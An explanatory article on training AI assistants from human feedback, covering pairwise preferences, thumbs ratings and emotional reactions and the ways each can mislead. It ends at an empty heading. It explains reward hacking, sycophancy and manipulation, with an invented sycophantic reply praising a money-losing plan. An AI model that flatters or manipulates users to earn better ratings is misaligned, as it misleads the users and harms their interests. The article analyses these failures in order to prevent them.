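# Emotional reactions and pairwise preferences as feedback for training AI assistants

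## What feedback can people give an assistant, and how does it train the model?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and use a tone people like. Some of this further training uses human feedback. The usual kind is a pairwise preference, a label recording which of two replies to the same prompt a person judged better. Another is binary feedback, a good-or-bad label on a single reply, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. People also react to replies with delight, annoyance, relief or anger, and developers can record these emotional reactions and train on them.

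### From a label to a changed model

After its first round of training, a model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method (Lambert, 2025), gives the example of a large model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain and an international convention on plant varieties. After further training, a similar model answered in two sentences.

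The training method that became standard dates from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, and has three steps. Developers first train the model to imitate about 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people. Labellers then compare replies to about 100,000 prompts, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the score a reply would get. Finally, the assistant answers another 100,000 or so prompts, and developers train it to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

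An invented example illustrates the last two steps. A user wants to sell a monthly box of regional cheeses for $30 and pastes the business plan into the chat. Each box costs $34 to fill and ship, so every sale loses money and selling more boxes increases the loss. In reply A, the assistant kindly points out this flaw and suggests two ways to fix the price. In reply B, it calls the plan inspired and offers to write the launch announcement.

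A labeller reads two replies and picks one. Training then adjusts a reward model so that it scores the chosen reply higher than the rejected one. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. The Bradley-Terry model is the formula that links the labeller's choice to the difference in scores. After training on many thousands of such pairs, the reward model can score replies that no person has read.

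Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, does the rest. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Left alone, this process can push the model into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. In the notation of Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

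$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $r$ the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

This objective has a known best solution, in which the odds of reply B over reply A equal the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either reply, B scores only 0.2 points higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal trained model then writes B about seven times as often as A. Real training only approaches this optimum, but a slight bias in the labels can still make the assistant strongly favor one kind of reply.

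The score also covers one reply at a time. Lambert explains in the textbook that in the standard set-up, training draws a prompt, scores the reply and moves on, and the reply has no effect on what comes next. The score therefore doesn't account for what later happens to the cheese business, unless whoever labelled the reply anticipated it.

Developers have varied this training method considerably since 2022. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but has the same objective. Companies also combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of signals covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and notes that the relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. Other language models now supply much of the feedback that people once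 gave, and in mathematics and programming an automatic check can often replace opinion. No such check exists for whether an assistant responded well to a hopeful cheese-seller. People still take part in the process, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid workers.

### What can go wrong with a score

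A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurement that usually goes along with the good replies the developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also describes user ratings as proxies for helpful conversation.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the developer wanted to measure. For example, if labellers tend to favour longer answers, the assistant learns to pad its answers.

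Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Reply B is sycophantic. The word covers more than compliments. OpenAI used it for a version of ChatGPT that was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

Manipulation here means earning better feedback by changing a user's feelings, beliefs or choices in ways that bypass their judgement. A manipulative reply to the cheese-seller might hint that friends who doubt the plan are jealous and that only the assistant understands it. Sycophancy differs in that it goes along with what the user already believes or hopes. A model can learn either behaviour without intending anything, because training reinforces whatever replies scored well.

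### Four differences that people run together

"Emotional feedback" and "preferences" can differ in four independent respects, though discussions often contrast them as if they differed in only one.

A person can give feedback by comparing two replies or by rating one. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, calls comparisons ordinal and ratings cardinal. A simple comparison shows which reply the person prefers, but not by how much. A rating shows how much the person likes a reply, but people use scales inconsistently, and one person's 3 may be another's 4. Comparisons can use numbered scales too. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows a five-point scale for comparing two replies, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated reply with a lower-rated one.

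Feedback can also give a reply one value or several. A thumbs up gives one value. A rubric with separate marks for accuracy, helpfulness, clarity, completeness and tone gives five, which makes it multi-dimensional feedback.

Feedback also depends on the question the person is answering. "Is this reply correct and useful?" calls for a considered judgement, while "How did this reply make you feel?" calls for a reaction. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of programmers at Google, point out that reactions can mislead, since a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project to train empathetic chatbots, cautions that considered judgements can mislead too, because what people say they prefer can differ from what they need in the moment. A reward model built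 only on their conscious self-assessment will therefore give high scores to some replies that don't deserve them. A thumbs up could be either a judgement or a reaction, because one user presses it after checking the answer and another because the answer was nice.

The last difference is who gives the feedback. Paid annotators follow written guidelines and have no stake in the cheese business. Users have a stake, and they know things about their own situation that an annotator cannot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements may not reflect what ordinary users care about. But users' closeness to the matter might also make them easier to flatter. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should label the replies to it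 at all.

Feedback can be emotional, multi-dimensional or both. A heart emoji is emotional but one-dimensional, a rubric of five quality scores is multi-dimensional but not emotional, and a record of delight, annoyance and trust as separate values is both. Paid annotators can also report feelings, and ordinary users can compare answers, as they do when ChatGPT shows them two side by side.

The distinction matters most for interpreting experiments. Meta trained a model on users' heart reactions, and the natural contrast is with a model trained on annotators' comparisons. Hearts differ from those comparisons in three ways, because they mark a single reply, express a feeling and come from users. If the two models behave differently, the feeling may or may not be the reason.

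### Where emotional reactions come from

The simplest feedback is a click, such as when a user of Meta's assistant presses on a reply and attaches a heart. Few people do this. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a missing reaction does not imply dislike, and that some replies draw reactions more readily than others regardless of quality. For example, a user is more likely to attach a heart to a warm goodbye than to a correct tax calculation.

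Developers can also ask people how they feel. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025), a study of empathy in chatbots, took ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 and rescaled them to between 0 and 1, so a 4 became a reward of 0.75. Self-report is direct, but it interrupts people and records the feeling only after they have stopped to think about it.

A third method is to infer the user's feeling from their next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model sort programmers' follow-up messages into five grades, from extremely negative to extremely positive. About 8% of interactions carried a positive or negative signal, while 0.6% received a thumbs up or down. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched 148,715 ChatGPT conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found them in about 13%. Their checklist includes gratitude and praise, but also factual errors and requests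 for revision, so it captures a lot besides emotion.

Feedback inferred from users' messages can also include the labelling model's own opinions. *WildReward* (2026) grades follow-up messages from 1 to 5 and reserves a 4 for clear positive emotion combined with real engagement. When a message is neutral or unclear, the paper's instructions let the labelling model raise or lower the score based on the quality of the assistant's reply instead, so some of the resulting "user reactions" are the model's judgements.

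Voice and facial expressions could also serve as feedback, since a microphone can pick up a sigh and a camera can pick up a frown. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tested something similar, using webcams to track where 59 paid participants looked while they read replies, and also logging their mouse movements. These signals raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. However, gaze shows attention, and people stare at things they hate as well as things they enjoy.

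The remaining source of feedback is a simulated user, a language model that plays a person during training. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent project, gives each simulated user a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes out the thoughts behind the change. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the conversation. *EIBench* (2026) tracks anger and trust separately, each normally moving by up to 8 points per turn, and instructs the simulator not to let "a single nice line" win it over. Simulators are inexpensive and can give feedback indefinitely, but their scores are a model's guess at how a person would feel.

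### One business plan, eight labels

The cheese-seller's two replies show how much the choice of scheme can matter. The case and the labels below are invented. The labels describe one plausible user who came to the chat excited and hoping for encouragement.

| Feedback scheme | Reply A (names the flaw) | Reply B (praises the plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference, from the user | Loses | Wins |
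| Pairwise preference, from an annotator whose guidelines stress accuracy | Wins | Loses |
| Thumbs up or down, from the user | Down, or no click | Up |
| Heart emoji, from the user | None | Heart |
| Accuracy, helpfulness, clarity, completeness and tone (1–5), from an annotator | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 4, 2, 5 |
| Delight, annoyance and trust (0–5), reported by the user | 1, 3, 4 | 5, 0, 3 |
| Feeling inferred from the user's next message | Negative: "Ugh. Are you sure about the shipping?" | Very positive: "This made my day!" |
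| Mood of a simulated user (0–100) | 40 | 90 |

Reply A wins outright only when an annotator does the labelling. Among the user's own labels, only the trust score favours A, and that score exists only because the scheme recorded trust separately from delight. The labels could have been different. A user who already suspected the sums were off might thank A and find B irritating, and a hurried annotator might miss the shipping cost and reward B for its enthusiasm.

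A month later, the same user might say something quite different. After reply A, they might say, "I sulked for an evening, then redid the numbers. I'm charging $42 now." After reply B, they might say, "I've shipped 600 boxes and lost $2,400 on them. Why didn't you tell me?" By then the heart, the thumbs up and the happy message may already be in the training data, but the complaint will be added only if someone goes back and asks the user.

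## What do pairwise and thumbs-up labels capture, and what do they lose?

### How choices become scores

Suppose 100 people compare the two replies to the cheese-seller, and 75 of them choose reply A, which points out the flaw. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into scores by assuming that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two scores:

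$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, which requires a score gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. A 90% chance requires a gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.20.

For each label, training penalises the reward model according to how unlikely it considered the person's choice:

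$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

With a 75–25 split, the average loss per label is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.56 at a gap of 1.10, and 0.80 at a gap of 3, where the model is overconfident and each of the 25 dissenting labels adds a large loss. Training therefore pulls the gap towards 1.10. Real datasets usually contain only one label per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, so the reward model has to estimate the split from labels on similar pairs.

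Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the gap, the predicted choices or the penalty. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model that training could reach. A choice between two bad replies therefore looks the same as a choice between two good ones. If one reply calls the cheese plan inspired, another promises that it will make millions, and 75% of people prefer the milder flattery, the gap is again 1.10. Lambert notes that models can still learn from a choice when every reply on offer is wrong. That's true, since moving from worse to better is progress, but the label doesn't show that both replies were unacceptable.

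Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model because it applies the same formula to the assistant itself. For the training objective in the previous section, the best possible model satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term is very hard to calculate, but it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Developers can therefore put the assistant's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry penalty:

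$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each update makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO simplifies training, but it learns from the same labels, so it lacks whatever information they leave out.

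### Why developers like comparisons

Comparing two answers is easier than writing one. Most people can tell which of two explanations of a tax rule is clearer, but far fewer could write a good one. Comparisons also don't require a shared rating scale, since a strict rater and a generous one will produce the same label if they agree on which answer is better.

A quick choice also contains a lot of information. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analysed HelpSteer3, a public dataset from Nvidia in which several annotators chose between replies, scored how strongly they felt and explained why. One annotator's choice alone supplied most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and the scores and comments added only a little. This test favoured comparisons, because it predicted another choice. The comments were much more useful for predicting how strong a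 preference was.

### How much better?

Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved reply in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements a similar, large score gap. The model uses agreement to measure importance, even though people can agree completely about something trivial.

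They also prove that no training method can always find the developer's preferred model from comparisons alone. For example, two models might differ on only two prompts, with the first model better on a medical question and the second better on a spelling question. Two developers might agree which reply is better in each case, but one cares more about medicine and the other about spelling. Their comparison labels would be identical, so any method that uses only those labels would give both developers the same model, and one developer would not get the model they prefer.

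One way to measure how much better one reply is than another is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. In one study, five labellers valued more than 25,000 pairs this way, though no money changed hands. In one pair, the worse reply to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error, "#NAME?", and the improvement was valued at 6.34. In another, both replies explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative, and the difference was valued at 0.13. Labellers reported that valuing each pair took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better reply.

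To test whether the values helped, Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the values led to the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. When they trained an ordinary chatbot, the two methods favoured the preferred reply about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%, but the values did better on pairs that labellers considered important and worse on matters of style. This is roughly what one would expect, since training that puts more weight on serious errors puts less on style.

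### Ties and "slightly better"

Annotators often record how much better one reply is than another, and developers then throw that detail away. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and reduced them to a binary signal for training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 marked the chosen reply as significantly, clearly, slightly or marginally better. Training treated the top two grades the same and discarded the rest.

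Liu and colleagues keep these labels by giving each one a number $Z$ between 0 and 1. A clear win for the first reply counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a clear loss as 0. The penalty becomes

$$-Z \ln \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - (1 - Z)\ln \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

so a tie pulls the two scores together, and "slightly better" pulls them towards a modest gap.

Their experiment used simulated labels. For each of about 80,000 pairs of replies, a reward model with 27 billion parameters estimated the chance that a person would prefer the first reply. If that chance was 80%, the simulation with only two labels recorded a win for the first reply 80% of the time and a loss 20% of the time. With ties allowed, it recorded a win 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, both schemes average 0.8, but the one with ties is less noisy.

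The researchers then trained two small reward models, five times for each scheme, and tested them on pairs from a different source. The table shows how often the models scored the better reply higher.

| Labels used in training | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (win or loss) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

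Most of the gain came from allowing ties. But on new pairs from the original dataset, the choice of labels made a difference of less than one percentage point. When the researchers held the number of examples fixed and varied the share of ties from 0 to 75%, accuracy on the outside test rose and fell without a steady trend. Training on ties alone failed completely, because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every reply the same score.

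The method assumes that annotators' labels are right on average, but people may not use "slightly better" consistently enough for that. Liu and colleagues suggest defining it in the guidelines, for example as a reply that 75% of people would prefer. With that definition, the finer label recovers how many people would agree, but not how much the difference matters to them, so the spelling fix and the medical correction would both be clear wins.

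### The missing reason

A label also doesn't record why someone chose a reply. An annotator who prefers reply A might value its accuracy, its kindness or its suggestions about pricing. The reward model has to infer the reason from what chosen replies tend to have in common, and it can learn to reward the wrong feature, such as length or agreement with the user.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows a problem with combining preferences based on different standards. It used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Reward models were trained on each half and on the whole, then tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for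 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The training data didn't record which standard each annotator had used, so the model trained on both halves blended the two.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range suggests people were judging by different standards. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the best version, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This approach can flag disagreement and score replies cautiously, but it can't recover the reason for any particular choice.

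### When people want different things

The same paper describes an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Poorer students may need that information to see how they can afford college.

In an invented example, reply A mentions the grant and reply B leaves it out. Of 100 students, 60 would each gain 1 unit of benefit from getting B instead of A, and the other 40 would each lose 5 units. If every student picks the reply that is better for them, B wins 60 of 100 comparisons, and the fitted gap favours B by $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41. Yet switching everyone from A to B would lower total welfare by 140 units ($60 \times 1 - 40 \times 5 = -140$). Training then amplifies the majority's mild preference. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a starting model that wrote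 both replies equally often, the ideal trained model writes B about 58 times as often as A.

Now suppose the 40 students lose only half a unit each. Switching to B would then raise total welfare by 40 units, but the labels would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when choices depend on hidden context, even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which reply has the higher average benefit. Hidden context is anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Here it is family income, but a user's mood could play the same role.

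With only two replies, pooled training follows the majority. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the alternatives. Adding a reply can therefore change which of the existing replies ranks higher. Suppose the developer adds reply C, a long guide to every kind of financial aid. The 60 well-off students rank the replies B, A, C, and the other 40 rank them A, C, B. Reply A now wins 40% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for an average of 70%. Reply B wins 60% of its comparisons with each, for an average of 60%. A gets the highest score, although 60% of students still prefer B to A. This happens to help the poorer students, but only because C was added. Ranking by Borda count also gives people a reason to lie, because the well-off students could Put B back in first place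 by claiming to prefer C to A.

Scores learned from pooled labels generally put replies in the right order if hidden differences between people affect every reply in the same way, like random noise. Inconsistent choices can help too. Suppose each student's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with benefits as the scores. Students who gain 1 unit from B then choose it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 5 almost never do. B wins 44 of 100 comparisons, so the fitted scores correctly favour A. But this works only up to a point, because a student who would lose 50 units from B would avoid it hardly more reliably than one who would lose 5.

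Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst-case loss when people choose in this noisy way. They describe the single reward model fitted to everyone as the preferences of a "mythical" user. They measure the loss as distortion, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that training delivers. If people pick the best possible reply over the worst 99.3% of the time, then for any method that uses one comparison per user, there are cases where distortion reaches about 2.5, so users get only about 40% of the achievable benefit. Standard training with a reward model or DPO can do considerably worse. Nash learning from human feedback, a less common method, searches for a mix of replies that no other mix beats in head-to-head choices, and its worst case matches the theoretical limit.

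Those are worst cases, and the losses in an ordinary population may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.28 on average. Serving different mixes to different groups reduced it to 1.08. The college chatbot could do something similar by mentioning the grant only to students who might qualify, but the developer would need to know something about each student that predicts what they need. Brodkey and colleagues show that without such information, the worst-case limit is unchanged.

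### What a thumb adds

A thumbs up or thumbs down rates a single reply, so users can reject both of two bad replies. A cheese-seller who wanted honest advice could give a thumbs down to both the reply that said "inspired" and the one that said "guaranteed to make millions". Binary feedback therefore records whether a reply was good enough, at least by that user's expectations, which a comparison cannot do. According to *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), it is also more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect.

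Developers have less control over thumbs than over pairwise labels. Annotators label the pairs they receive, but users decide for themselves when to rate a reply, and in the Google study described earlier only 0.6% of interactions received a thumbs up or down. The users who do rate replies may be unusually pleased, unusually angry or simply more inclined to give feedback. A pairwise comparison also keeps the prompt and the person the same, so a preference usually reflects some difference between the replies. Thumbs come from different people asking different things, so a lower share of thumbs up for tax answers than for birthday poems wouldn't show that the tax answers were worse.

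Thumbs also don't come in pairs, so DPO can't use them directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) to learn from unpaired good and bad examples. They based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began, $r = \ln\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$, and compares it with a reference point $z_0$, the model's average drift. Training then tries to maximise

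$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the reply was good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if the reply was bad} \end{cases}$$

Good replies score higher as their probability rises above the reference point $z_0$, and bad replies score higher as their probability falls below it. Crude changes that raise a good reply's probability also tend to raise $z_0$, which cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what makes the good replies good. The curve flattens at both ends, which limits the influence of examples that look badly mislabelled but can also keep the model from learning enough from difficult ones under KTO.

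In KTO, the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ control how much good and bad examples count. They are equal by default, and developers mainly adjust them when one kind of label is scarce. The method is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose experiments found that the typical person felt a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain, but it doesn't measure how strongly any user felt.

In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. It still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers threw away 90% of the good examples. In another test, they kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO's answers then beat the dataset's reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO, although the margins of error overlap.

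These results show that the training method works, but they are much weaker evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The researchers made their binary labels by splitting preference pairs, marking each chosen reply as good and each rejected one as bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive, since an excellent reply that narrowly loses to another excellent reply gets marked as bad. The labels also came from datasets assembled for comparison, so they don't reflect the self-selection of users who choose to rate a reply.

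Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result with another method in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 human comparisons, using binary and pairwise versions of the method. After two rounds, the binary version beat an older OpenAI model in 47.7% of automated judgements, the pairwise version in 54.7%, and DPO in 50.2%. So the training method can determine which format performs better, even when the underlying judgements are the same.

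KTO doesn't solve the problem of the college chatbot either. If 60 students mark B as good and A as bad, and 40 do the reverse, KTO with its default weights makes B more likely relative to A. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage over DPO, which can favour the minority's reply if the starting model already strongly favoured it. But following the majority more faithfully is worse for the students who need the grant.

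## What do emotional reactions add, and how well can they be measured?

### Ways to describe a feeling

Psychologists usually separate emotions from moods and attitudes. An emotion is a short, fairly intense response to a particular event, a mood is weaker and lasts longer, and an attitude is a stable leaning for or against something. Hasan and Bunescu (2025) take these distinctions from the psychologist Klaus Scherer in *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*. In *Leveraging Descriptions of Emotional Preferences in Recommender Systems*, Hasan and Bunescu (2025) point out that recommender systems usually try to predict only one of these states, liking, which is an attitude. Pairwise preferences and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings similarly record whether a person favoured a reply, but not whether it amused, soothed or alarmed them.

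The simplest way to describe an emotion is with two numbers, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to worked up). Delight and relief are both pleasant, but arousal is high in delight and low in relief. The two numbers are easy to collect, but they barely distinguish anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

Another approach sorts emotions into categories. The best-known list has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Longer lists seem to capture more. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) let people choose from 34 emotions after watching short videos and found 21 distinct dimensions in their answers.

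Appraisal theory tries to explain where the emotion categories come from. It holds that an emotion reflects a person's judgement of whether an event helps or hinders their goals, who caused it, and whether anything can be done about it. Anger typically goes with an obstacle that someone is to blame for, and sadness with a loss that can't be undone. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes an extension of the theory in which observers first infer the other person's judgements and only then name the emotion.

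### Why did the reply fail?

Appraisal is the most useful of these ideas for a developer because it links a feeling to a reason. The table shows three invented versions of reply A, each of which could get a thumbs down from the cheese-seller.

| What reply A did | The user's appraisal | Likely feeling | What the developer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the shipping cost, so the flaw it found isn't real | "It made a mistake and wasted my time" | Irritation | Accuracy |
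| Found a real flaw and said only "This plan loses money" | "It doesn't care about what I'm trying to do" | Hurt | Tone |
| Found a real flaw and explained it kindly | "My plan won't work as it stands" | Disappointment | Nothing |

Training on thumbs ratings alone would discourage all three, including the one the developer wants more of. With a record of the feelings, the developer might be able to tell them apart.

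An emotional reaction might show how a user judged a reply, but the link between such appraisals and feelings is loose. Some people get irritated at bad news even when it is accurate and kindly put. A developer who wants to know whether a reply was wrong could ask about that directly, with a question like "Was anything in this reply wrong?" But people rarely bother to explain themselves. *FB/Discord Style Reacts*, a post on the forum LessWrong about adding reaction buttons to the site, predicts that if people had to give reasons for a downvote, most would stop giving feedback. The post presents this as an untested guess. If it's right, the case for emotional reactions is partly that they take little effort, since a one-word button for "hurt" or "confused" captures some of the reason.

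### Angry at what?

A feeling also has a target, which most records of emotion leave out. For example, a tenant might ask an assistant whether the landlord can keep the deposit, and reply angrily when the assistant correctly explains that the lease allows it. The anger may be aimed at the landlord, the lease, the assistant's breezy tone, or all three. If training treats every angry message as evidence of a bad reply, the assistant learns to make bad news vague or leave it out. Positive reactions can be misread too, because a user who has just learned of a tax refund will be delighted with almost any reply that mentions it.

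Sadness is even harder to interpret. Someone who asks whether an old, sick dog is likely to recover may be sad after an honest answer and relieved after a false one. In this case sadness follows the better answer, so rewarding good feelings would favour the false one.

Even a positive reaction can mean several things. *FB/Discord Style Reacts* gives the example of clicking "Love" when a friend writes that their pet has died, which expresses sympathy rather than pleasure at the news. The post also distinguishes cheering from approval, because people on social platforms react partly to show whose side they're on. This should be less of a problem in a private chat with an assistant, where there is no audience.

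Timing is another problem, because people appraise events using what they know at the time. A cheese-seller who hasn't noticed that every box loses money will be sincerely delighted by praise for the plan. Even an instrument that measured this delight perfectly would give the developer a misleading label. The user's pairwise preference would have the same defect, so this is a problem with immediate feedback in any format.

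### Faces

Emotional reactions can serve as feedback only if a developer can find out what a user felt. Companies have sold software that they say can read emotions from facial expressions. Such products rely on the idea that people scowl when angry, frown when sad and so on. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on whether this is true. They cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face during an emotional episode about 22% of the time, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31.

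Those figures describe how often people feel an emotion without showing it on their faces. Most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion it is taken to show, so that rate is less clear. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, so a programmer might scowl throughout a difficult but excellent reply.

Psychologists still disagree about whether emotions reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect size for co-occurrence of 0.13 counting only complete expressions and 0.23 including partial ones, with a correlation of 0.30 for intensity. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*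 (2023), argued that the same data show a substantial association, larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology.

Both sides have a point, because a correlation of 0.30 can be large for psychology and still be of little use for judging what one person feels. At that correlation, if feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, someone whose expression is more intense than average has about a 60% chance of feeling more intensely than average, compared with 50% by chance.

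Facial expressions predict feelings much better when both are averaged across many people. Cowen and colleagues collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 videos, along with each viewer's report of what they felt. Average expressions predicted average feelings well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, while predictions from one person's expressions were only modestly accurate. The conditions were favourable because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively. The lead researchers also work at Hume AI, a company that sells tools for analysing expression. More importantly for assistants, about 19 English-language participants responded to each video, whereas usually only one person reads a given reply. A reward model can remove some of the random error by pooling reactions to similar replies, but it can't remove consistent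 error, such as that from users who smile politely at everything.

Consistent errors of that kind seem common. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, call the link between feelings and faces "weak and variable" and note that people often mask what they feel, for example by smiling to hide anger at a boss. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers were made to feel angry, sad or joyful, and they reported feeling the intended emotion. Yet their measured facial anger and sadness hardly differed between the three conditions, and they showed about as much facial joy when angry as when joyful. A system that rewarded smiles would have scored the angry calls about as highly as the joyful ones.

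A developer would want to detect regret in a customer who had followed bad advice, but regret may not show on the face. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists it among the emotions that appear to lack a distinctive expression.

Better cameras and software can only partly solve this problem. In a 2017 contest described by Barrett and colleagues, algorithms that identified facial movements in everyday photographs were less than 83% accurate when compared with expert coders. Current software may well do better, but even if it tracked every muscle perfectly, we would still have to infer feelings from the movements. Bodily measurements have the same problem. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same.

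### Words, ratings and clicks

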